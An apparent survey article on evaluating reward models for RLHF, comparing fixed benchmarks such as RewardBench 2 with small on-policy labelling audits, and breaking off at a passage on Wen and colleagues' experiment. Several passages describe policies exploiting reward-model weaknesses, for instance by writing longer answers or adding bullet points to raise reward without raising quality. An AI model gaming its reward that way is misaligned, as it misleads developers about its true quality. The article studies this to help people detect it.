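# Evaluating reward models with a fixed benchmark and small on-policy labelling audits

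## Reward models, fixed benchmarks and on-policy audits

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number as a substitute for a person's judgement of the response. Developers use reward models to train language models and to choose among their outputs, because human judgement is too slow and expensive to use at every step. In an early OpenAI study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on two million responses, scored by a reward model that had learned from as few as 5,000 human comparisons.

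Many reward models are free to download, and a team that trains its own usually ends up with several versions to choose from. The team can run every candidate on a benchmark, a set of responses whose quality people have already labelled. It can also collect new labels on the outputs of the language model that the reward model will steer, which takes more work. The two methods can be combined by using the benchmark to narrow the list and a small batch of new labels to choose among the remaining candidates. Whether the second step is worth the effort depends on how reward models work and how they fail.

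### Training on preference pairs

People are poor at giving consistent marks out of ten. Ziegler and colleagues noticed this in early experiments and asked their labellers to pick the best of four responses instead. Today, labellers usually compare two responses to the same prompt. The response they pick is called "chosen" and the other "rejected".

To learn from such choices, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores to preferences. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

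P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))].

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a raw score of 4 from one reward model can't be compared with a raw score of 4 from another.

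Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability it assigns to the labellers' choices. It does this by lowering the average loss across pairs, where the loss for each pair is log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)). The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two points, so pairs the model ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on training. The datasets can be large. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a commercial language model, describes a reward model trained on about 4 million lower-quality samples and then about 350,000 high-quality ones. Other reward models relabelled the first batch, so not all of the labels came directly from people.

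### Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning

The language model whose outputs the reward model scores is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. A reward model can improve the policy's outputs in two main ways.

Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This shifts the distribution of outputs away from the policy's own. Researchers measure the shift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. It is about 1.8 for 16 samples and takes about 60,000 samples to reach 10, so best-of-N stays fairly close to the policy for any practical N.

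Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an update makes the answers that beat expectations more probable and the others less so. PPO restrains each update so that the policy stays near its own recent version. Developers usually add a separate KL penalty, which ties the policy to the version from before training began:

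R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here π is the current policy, π₀ is the initial one, and β sets how strongly drift is penalized. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are still valid. The whole procedure, from human comparisons to the trained policy, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

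Overoptimisation occurs outside that range. It is the stage of training at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a method that most later work has copied. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised against the smaller ones. The gold score first rose and then fell, under both best-of-N and PPO. In their runs, the KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping, though they warned that this could depend on the settings.

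How far a policy can safely be optimised against a reward model depends on how much the reward model has learned. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and M is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation adds no gain and risks overoptimisation. Labelling more comparisons raises the attainable gain, but slowly.

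In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) use the term policy regret for the quality lost by optimising against an imperfect reward model instead of the true reward. If training on people's real preferences would have raised a policy's quality by ten points and training on the reward model raises it by six, the regret is four points. Nobody can train on the true reward outside a synthetic experiment, so tests of reward models have to predict regret.

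### Accuracy

The usual predictor is accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model ranks the better response first. Suppose that labellers have marked the better response in five pairs, and that a reward model gives these scores:

| Pair | Score of the better response | Score of the worse response | Right order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | yes |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | yes |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.9 | no |
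| 4 | 3.0 | −1.5 | yes |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | yes |

Four of the five are in the right order, so the accuracy is 80%. A coin would average 50%. (Some benchmarks set one good response against three bad ones, which brings the chance level down to 25%.)

Accuracy ignores the size of the margin and which pairs the reward model gets wrong. Pair 2 counts as much as pair 4, although the margin is 0.2 for pair 2 and 4.5 for pair 4. A second reward model that got pair 3 right and pair 4 wrong would also score 80%, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two models. The score also applies only to these five pairs. If another language model had written the responses, both reward models might have done better or worse, and not necessarily by the same amount.

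### Paying for labels once, or every time

A fixed benchmark is a set of prompts and responses that is labelled once and then reused by everyone. For example, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models on RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 prompts. Once the labelling is done, evaluating another reward model takes only the computing time to score the responses. The drawback is that the responses come from whichever language models the benchmark's builders had available.

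During training, by contrast, the reward model scores only what the current policy writes, on the prompts in the training set. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that benchmark accuracy may mislead when those prompts and outputs differ substantially from the benchmark's. In an on-policy audit, the team addresses this by sampling responses from the policy, labelling a small set of them, and checking the reward models against the new labels. The team has to repeat the audit for a different policy, or after enough further training of the same one, because the responses will have changed.

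Researchers have long collected fresh labels to train reward models rather than to audit them. Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons of the policy's outputs as it changed, and retrained the reward model on them 19 times during a run. On one summarisation task, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's outputs. An audit needs far fewer labels than this kind of retraining because it only has to rank existing reward models.

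Labels on the policy's own outputs do not necessarily predict better. Wen and colleagues built test sets from the responses of single language models, including the model they later optimised, and compared each with the original mixed responses of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. With the policy's own responses, the rank correlation between accuracy and regret was slightly higher under PPO (0.65 versus 0.61) but lower under best-of-N (0.64 versus 0.75). Their reward models all came from one base model and differed only in how many training labels the experimenters had flipped. This makes the comparison clean but narrow, since candidates from different developers differ in many other ways.

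The term "on-policy" has several meanings in the literature. Razin and colleagues call an output on-policy if the current policy produced it. Malik and colleagues call a reward model on-policy if it descends from the same base or post-trained model as the policy. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) uses the term for a reward model whose training responses came from the policy. Meeting one of these definitions does not imply meeting the others. Below, "on-policy" describes only outputs, and "lineage match" means that a reward model and a policy share an ancestor.

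### The two-stage design

The combined procedure has five steps:

1. Score every candidate on the fixed benchmark.
2. Keep the few that do best. These are the finalists.
3. Sample fresh responses from the policy, on the kind of prompts it will meet in use.
4. Label a small number of them, usually by having a person or another trusted judge pick the better response in each pair.
5. Choose the finalist whose rankings agree best with the new labels.

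A team with twenty candidate reward models might audit three finalists and pay for two hundred labels. All three can score the same two hundred pairs, so the cost depends almost entirely on the number of pairs. When the policy changes, the team repeats steps 3 to 5. It repeats steps 1 and 2 only when new candidates or a better benchmark appear.

At one extreme of this design, the team skips the audit and picks the reward model with the highest benchmark score. This requires no extra labelling but sometimes leads to a bad policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a study of how to generate preference data cheaply, reports that a reward model with a superior RewardBench 2 score significantly degraded the fine-tuned models when its scores were used as labels. *R-Align* (2026) describes a more controlled case. Two reward models that write out their judgements, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, performed about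 equally on three benchmarks. Each then supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter policy in the same setup. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on general, science, code and instruction-following tests. These cases don't show how often such failures happen, since researchers have more reason to write up a surprise than a benchmark that worked.

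At the other extreme, the team skips the proxies, trains a policy with every candidate reward model and compares the resulting policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) did roughly this to choose a reward model, with candidates from 7 to 72 billion parameters and one 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest candidate gave the best results on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, but a higher RewardBench score did not reliably lead to better ArenaHard results. The runs also showed behaviour that accuracy figures would have missed. With the smallest reward model, the policy tended to gain reward by writing longer answers, while answer length was much more stable with the largest.

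Full policy training is the most direct test of a reward model, but it takes a lot of compute. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 156 training runs. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), the reinforcement-learning runs took about 2,950 GPU-hours, while all the scoring, sampling and reward-model training took under 100. Wen and colleagues also note that when a policy turns out badly, the result alone cannot show whether the reward model or the optimisation was at fault.

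The two-stage design falls between these extremes. It seems sensible, but the case for it rests on studies of its parts. No published study appears to have compared the complete sequence with benchmark-only selection or full training.

Some related work addresses similar problems. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) picks the best language model for a task by labelling only the most informative queries. Its method needed up to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest rival, but it selects language models, whereas an audit selects the reward models that score them. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) selects reward models, but makes a new choice for each preference pair during training.

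*FIESTA* (2019) had already used the idea of dropping weak candidates early, applying sequential halving to the choice of language-processing models. With four models and sixteen evaluations, sequential halving evaluates each model twice, drops the worse two, and divides the remaining eight evaluations between the other two. All sixteen evaluations measure the same thing, so a good model is dropped in the first round only by chance, and more evaluations make that less likely. The two-stage design changes what it measures between rounds. Its first round measures accuracy on other models' responses, so a candidate that does poorly there but would have suited the policy well is dropped however many benchmark questions are added.

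## What a fixed benchmark can and cannot screen out

Screening reward models with a benchmark works only if their benchmark scores, which are based on other models' responses, predict how well they perform in use. Malik and colleagues tested this for RewardBench 2 and found that its scores predicted performance well in best-of-N sampling but badly in PPO.

### How RewardBench 2 scores a reward model

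The 1,865 prompts fall into six domains:

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different question |
| Factuality | 475 | It contains factual errors |
| Safety | 450 | It handles a risky request badly, for instance by complying |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the wrong answer |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It breaks a checkable rule, such as "answer without the letter u" |
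| Ties | 102 | It gives a wrong answer to a question with many right ones, such as "name a color of the rainbow" |

In every domain except Ties, the reward model scores four responses to each prompt and gets credit only if the one correct response has the highest score. In Ties, it has to score all the correct answers above all the incorrect ones. It gets further credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones.

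About 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions people typed to chatbots, and most of the responses come from a pool of 20 language models. Malik and colleagues checked every math and safety example by hand. For factuality, they used two language models as judges and discarded the roughly 30% of examples on which the judges disagreed. In more than half of the factuality examples, some responses came from a model told to make subtle errors. Reward models caught these planted errors more easily than natural ones. A policy in training makes only natural errors, so this part of the benchmark is easier than scoring that policy's responses.

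The overall score is a plain average of the six domain scores, which gives a Ties prompt almost five times the weight of a Focus prompt. This weighting also makes the score noisier than an equally weighted average of all 1,865 prompts would be. A rough calculation from the domain sizes puts the standard error at about one point. Eight of the leading models scored between 75.3 and 76.7, so another draw of prompts could easily change their order.

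Running the benchmark on an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about eight minutes, so a team could test twenty of them in under three hours.

### Best-of-16 sampling

For the best-of-N test, Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Tulu 3 8B SFT is a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, fine-tuned only on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Each of 113 reward models then scored the answers, and the researchers graded the one it scored highest for each prompt.

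The average grade had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. (A Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear relationship.) The domain scores were also informative, and the math score predicted results on mathematics and coding tests especially well. A team with a narrow use in mind may therefore learn more from one domain score than from the average across domains.

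The experiment favoured a high correlation because the 113 reward models covered a wide range of quality and the researchers deliberately chose a weak generator. When they tried three stronger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice between them mattered little. The figure of 0.87 therefore applies to a policy that still makes many mistakes. For a strong policy on easy prompts, a better reward model may make little difference.

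### PPO with 17 reward models

In the PPO experiment, Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu model and using prompts from the Tulu preference data, a set of 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o. They averaged each policy's results over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. It scored 60.3 after training on the same preference data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favour chosen over rejected responses without a separate reward model.

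| Reward model's starting point | Its preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matched lineage and prompts** | | | | |
| Tulu 8B RL | Skywork + Tulu | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork + Tulu | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B RL | Skywork + Tulu | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
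| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| **Matched, but trained on flipped labels** | | | | |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| **Mismatched lineage** | | | | |
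| Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork + Tulu | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork + Tulu | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| **Mismatched prompts** | | | | |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

Nine of the reward models had matched lineage, matched prompts and sound labels. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies they produced all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5 on the benchmark.

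A reward model built on Llama 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark score, 72.6, but the policy trained with it reached only 54.5, barely above the starting point and the third-worst result of the 17. Another Llama-based reward model scored 69.5, and its policy reached 56.4. That matched the policy trained with a Tulu-based reward model that the researchers had deliberately degraded with flipped labels. They repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained.

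The Llama Instruct and Tulu models counted as mismatched even though both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in their later training. The effect of mismatched prompts is harder to isolate because the Skywork data differ from the Tulu data in both labels and prompts, and either difference could have lowered the results.

Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs across various training settings. This is a reasonable way to compare what each reward model can achieve, but it hides overoptimisation, because a policy that peaked at a score of 60 and then collapsed would look as good as one that stayed at 60.

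The best-of-16 results cast some doubt on the two-stage design. The three Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among the Tulu policy's own answers, but they were poor at training it. An audit of outputs from the untrained policy would test much the same skill, so it might have favoured the same three. However, the two experiments used different prompts, so an audit on the training prompts might do better.

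Another fixed benchmark would not have helped either. Across the 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on the original RewardBench, on RM-Bench and on the two parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations. The Llama-based reward models ranked first or tied for first on all of them.

### Restriction of range

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the policy's score after PPO is 0.72. Without the sabotaged reward model that scored 6.1, the correlation falls to 0.21.

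A correlation over a wide range of candidates usually overstates how well a score can order the best few, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. The finalists' benchmark scores differ less than those of the full pool, but other factors affect the outcome as strongly as before, so score differences explain less of the variation in outcomes.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the relationship is a straight line with even scatter. Let r be the correlation among all candidates, and let u be the standard deviation of the finalists' benchmark scores divided by that of all the candidates' scores. The correlation among the finalists is then

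r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If benchmark scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation among the top fifth of candidates is about 0.47 times that of the full pool (u ≈ 0.47). This would reduce the best-of-16 correlation from 0.87 to about 0.64. Among the top twentieth, it would be about 0.55. The benchmark would still help to order the finalists, but it would often put the wrong one first.

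In the PPO results, benchmark accuracy and policy performance have a correlation of 0.88 across the twelve reward models with matched lineage and prompts, including the three with flipped labels. For the nine without flipped labels, the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.5, but the actual figure is −0.26. Nine models are too few to conclude that the true correlation is negative, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.5. But their policies differ by only 1.2 points, which suggests that in this setup, once a reward model is good enough, extra benchmark accuracy does not improve the policy.

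Wen and colleagues created their spread of reward models by flipping labels, so the same caution applies to the correlations they reported between accuracy and regret.

### Human votes on nine top-ranked reward models

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) studied only reward models with high scores on the original RewardBench. They chose nine popular, recent ones, expecting these to be the hardest to tell apart. This was part of the work on their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

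The researchers first used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored all of them. For each prompt, the response it scored highest became the chosen response, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. DPO training on the nine resulting datasets produced nine policies, which the researchers put on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Users cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

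| Reward model | Arena score of the resulting policy |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| *No further training* | *1178* |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly below the original model, although each score has a margin of error of about ten points. The largest reward model came last. On Chatbot Arena's scale, the 44-point gap between the top and bottom policies means users would prefer the top one about 56% of the time.

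The experiment tested nine reward models picked for their high RewardBench scores. The negative correlation among them shows that the benchmark's ranking of top models was no guide to what users would prefer. RewardBench may still be useful for screening out weak models, but the experiment couldn't test this because it included none.

Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on their own set of 16,038 human preferences predicted the Arena scores much better, with a correlation of 0.77. Reward models did best downstream when their accuracy was high in every category of prompt, and a low quantile of the category scores was a better predictor than the average. One plausible reason is that a policy can exploit a reward model wherever it is weak. These figures are probably optimistic because the researchers compared many combinations of metrics and domains on only nine reward models, so some will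 fit well by chance.

The use of DPO also limits the result. The reward models scored only the original policy's responses, once, before training began, so the experiment could not reveal the overoptimisation that can develop under PPO. Frick and colleagues note that an online method such as PPO might need different qualities in a reward model. Their procedure is closer to best-of-16 sampling followed by training on the highest-scoring responses than to PPO.

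### Similar accuracy, different policies

The collapse described in *R-Align* happened in online training. The paper's two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which write out their judgements, had almost identical accuracies: 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE's human preferences.

Their reasons were less similar. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each correct choice and check whether the reward model's explanation matched it. They call a right choice with a wrong reason "spurious correctness". In their example, someone's presentation went badly, and a judge correctly chooses the sympathetic reply, but for its bullet points. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices were spurious, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. The other two benchmarks showed a similar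 gap.

This plausibly explains the collapse. On a fixed benchmark, the better response may happen to be the one with bullet points, so a judge that rewards bullet points picks the right answer. But a policy in training can add bullet points to any response, including bad ones.

Across the reward models in the study, accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policy, at 0.22 to 0.38 depending on the benchmark. The share of choices with both the right answer and the right reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this difference comes from one reward model, RRM-32B. Among the six other reward models for which the paper gives final policy scores, the correlation with accuracy is between 0.65 and 0.81. Accuracy therefore ranked most of these reward models fairly well but failed to flag RRM-32B, which produced a very poor policy. Checking the reasons would have flagged it,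 but that check works only for reward models that write reasons.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a milder version of the same problem in creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on pairs of Reddit stories, with votes as labels, and used it as the "gold" standard, like the large reward model in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments. They then trained smaller judges on its labels and used them to supervise policies through online DPO, in which the current policy generates new pairs of responses throughout training.

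The researchers saved one of the smaller judges at several points during training. Its accuracy on a fixed set of stories rose from 59.7% to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but training a policy with the 250-step version produced a better policy than training with the 300-step version.

They also compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed set at every size. Yet the verdict-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, by an average of 126 Elo points at the peak over all eight. (Elo is a rating scale that converts wins and losses into points.)

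Larger differences in accuracy were still informative. Training a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge raised its accuracy from about 60% to 83%, and the policy trained with the trained judge peaked higher than the one trained with the untrained judge. But by step 460, the trained judge's policy had fallen from 803 to 501, below the 542 of the untrained judge's policy.

The comparison between the two types of judge has two weaknesses. First, the gold judge was a verdict-only model, so it may share preferences with the verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different language model compare 80 pairs of stories, the verdict-only side won 42, close to an even split. Second, the two types of judge were trained by different methods, so the reasoning step may not explain the difference between them. The result is still a problem for a benchmark screen, because a team relying on the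 accuracy figures would have picked the reasoning judges.

Newer benchmarks don't necessarily solve the problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of responses in which both are generally good but only one suits the particular user. Ma and colleagues validated it against downstream results from best-of-16 sampling and PPO, using six reward models and a policy with half a billion parameters. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for the two older personalised benchmarks they tested. With six reward models, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so these results do not establish the paper's claim that the benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

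### Contamination

A public benchmark can also lose value after its release. If its examples get into training data, or developers keep adjusting their reward models to raise the score, the score stops measuring general ability.

Malik and colleagues found that scores on the original RewardBench and the new benchmark agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own. They suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the original benchmark.

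Reward models also score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor, but much of that drop may come from the format, because picking the best of four responses is harder than picking the better of two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scores 79.5% on the standard RewardBench 2 and 90.1% on the pairwise version in *R-Align*, which leaves out the Ties subset.

Contamination can also make a benchmark look more predictive than it is. If the benchmark and the downstream tests use the same prompts, their results will agree more than they would if the downstream prompts were new. The correctness part of PPE takes its prompts from well-known tests such as MATH and IFEval, which many developers also use to grade their policies. Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2's prompts with twenty common tests and made sure that none overlapped.

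Those prompts were new in 2025, but developers have had access to them since. Frick and colleagues propose collecting fresh Chatbot Arena votes whenever leakage becomes a concern, which means the benchmark would need new votes repeatedly. An on-policy audit avoids this leakage because its responses don't exist until the policy generates them.

### Choosing finalists from the 17 reward models

In the PPO experiments, keeping only the three reward models with the highest RewardBench 2 scores, out of 17, would have left three Llama-based models, and the best policy trained with any of them scored 56.4. No audit could have fixed this, because the screen would already have removed every good candidate. Keeping five would have added two Tulu-based reward models, whose policies scored 59.8 and 60.4.

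Checking the lineage and training data before looking at the scores is a cheaper remedy. If the team first set aside the five mismatched reward models, the top three would give policies at 59.8, 60.4 and 59.9, compared with 60.7 for the best of all 17. The benchmark would also have ranked the three sabotaged reward models last, though real candidates are seldom that bad. How many finalists to keep beyond this depends on the labelling budget.

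With those three finalists, a perfect audit could improve the policy by at most 0.6 points. An audit would be much more useful if the finalists included a model like RRM-32B, which passed three benchmarks and then produced a very poor policy. But those benchmarks measured accuracy, as a basic audit does, so the audit would help only if RRM-32B were less accurate on the policy's own outputs than on the benchmark responses.

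## How a reward model's quality depends on the policy and the prompts

A reward model's accuracy depends partly on the comparisons used to test it, so it can easily be less accurate on a policy's outputs than on a benchmark's responses.

### One reward model with two accuracies

Razin and colleagues define accuracy for a prompt x and a distribution D over pairs of responses, where D gives the probability that each pair appears in the test. The accuracy of a reward model r is the probability that it puts a pair from D in the same order as the true reward r*:

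acc(r; x, D) = P[sign(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) = sign(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′))].

The accuracy on a set of prompts is the average over the set.

Suppose that a prompt has only four possible responses, and that two policies write them with different frequencies:

| Response | Reward model's score | Share of policy 1's outputs | Share of policy 2's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 2.0 | 40% | 10% |
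| Good | 0.5 | 10% | 40% |
| Fair | 1.0 | 10% | 40% |
| Poor | −1.0 | 40% | 10% |

The reward model's only mistake is scoring the fair response above the good one. Among pairs of different responses drawn from policy 1, only 3% compare the good response with the fair one, so the reward model is 97% accurate. With policy 2, 48% of the pairs do, and accuracy drops to 52%, barely better than chance.

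The choice of prompts also affects a reward model's measured accuracy. A reward model that is 90% accurate on mathematics and 60% accurate on chat scores 84% on a test with four mathematics prompts for every chat prompt. If the proportions are reversed, it scores 66%.

A benchmark can therefore mislead a team through prompt mismatch, where its prompts differ from those the policy will receive, or through response mismatch, where its responses come from models other than the policy. An audit removes both mismatches, but the team has to pay for new labels each time. A benchmark built on the team's own prompts removes only prompt mismatch, but its labels are a one-time cost. The case for an audit depends partly on how much harm response mismatch does by itself.

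### Reward variance

The size of the margins, which accuracy doesn't measure, matters for reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues use reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. In the example above, the reward variance is 1.82 for policy 1 and 0.51 for policy 2. Doubling every score would quadruple both variances, so comparing variances across reward models requires putting their scores on a common scale first.

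Methods such as PPO learn from the differences between scores, so training has almost no signal if all the responses the policy is likely to write get nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. If V is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times higher. Earlier work had shown that a low variance makes the gradient small. The new proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins.

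Accuracy doesn't appear in this bound. A reward model can rank every response correctly and still give nearly equal scores to the ones the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while some almost entirely inaccurate one raises the true reward quickly. The inaccurate one only has to score a single good response far above everything else. Accuracy is still useful, since a fuller version of the theorem shows that both good and bad reward models for training exist at almost every level of accuracy, and inaccurate ones are usually more prone to overoptimisation later in training. The result also doesn't apply to best-of-N sampling, where only the order of the scores matters and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

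A further theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy. Suppose a and b are both good responses. Reward model A gives a high score to a and the same low score to everything else, and reward model B does this for b. A policy that sometimes writes a but almost never writes b learns quickly from A but very slowly from B, because B gives nearly all of the policy's outputs the same score. A policy that sometimes writes b but almost never writes a learns faster from B, even though both policies start with the same expected true reward.

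The theorems that compare reward models treat the policy as a table with a separate adjustable number for each response, and all three assume exact gradients. Real language models share parameters between responses and learn from samples, so Razin and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using RLOO, a method related to PPO that uses less compute. They used ArmoRM, an open reward model, as the true reward.

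Five of their reward models differed only in the share of training prompts whose responses the policy had written. Responses to the other prompts came from UltraFeedback's own mix of models. The researchers made a sixth reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

| Training pairs written by the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
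|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| *Squeezed ArmoRM* | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. In the first few passes, some of the imperfect reward models raised the policy's true reward faster than ArmoRM itself, whose variance was only 0.256. They later lost this advantage because the true reward levelled off sooner with them and could then fall.

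The negative correlations depend heavily on the squeezed model, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. The paper's rank correlations imply that the six reward models finished in this order: 50%, 75%, 100%, 25%, squeezed ArmoRM and 0%. Without the squeezed model, the rank correlation with the gain in true reward is 0.6 for accuracy on the policy's outputs and −0.3 for accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses. Both accuracies use the same prompts, so the difference must come from the responses. But five reward models are very few, and accuracy on the policy's outputs ranks them in the same order as reward variance does, so the experiment can't show which of the two led to larger gains.

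Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several Pythia and Llama policies, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

A team can measure reward variance without labels by sampling several of the policy's responses to each training prompt and scoring them with every finalist reward model. The team can then see which models barely distinguish between responses to the same prompt.

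### Ten reward models and 90 comparisons

Wen and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a benchmark's responses and the policy's own. They merged eight public preference datasets into about 112,000 comparisons and made ten versions of the training data, each with a different share of its labels flipped. They trained a reward model on each version, always starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each of the ten models could serve as the true, or gold, reward, with each of the other nine as an imperfect substitute, which gave 90 combinations.

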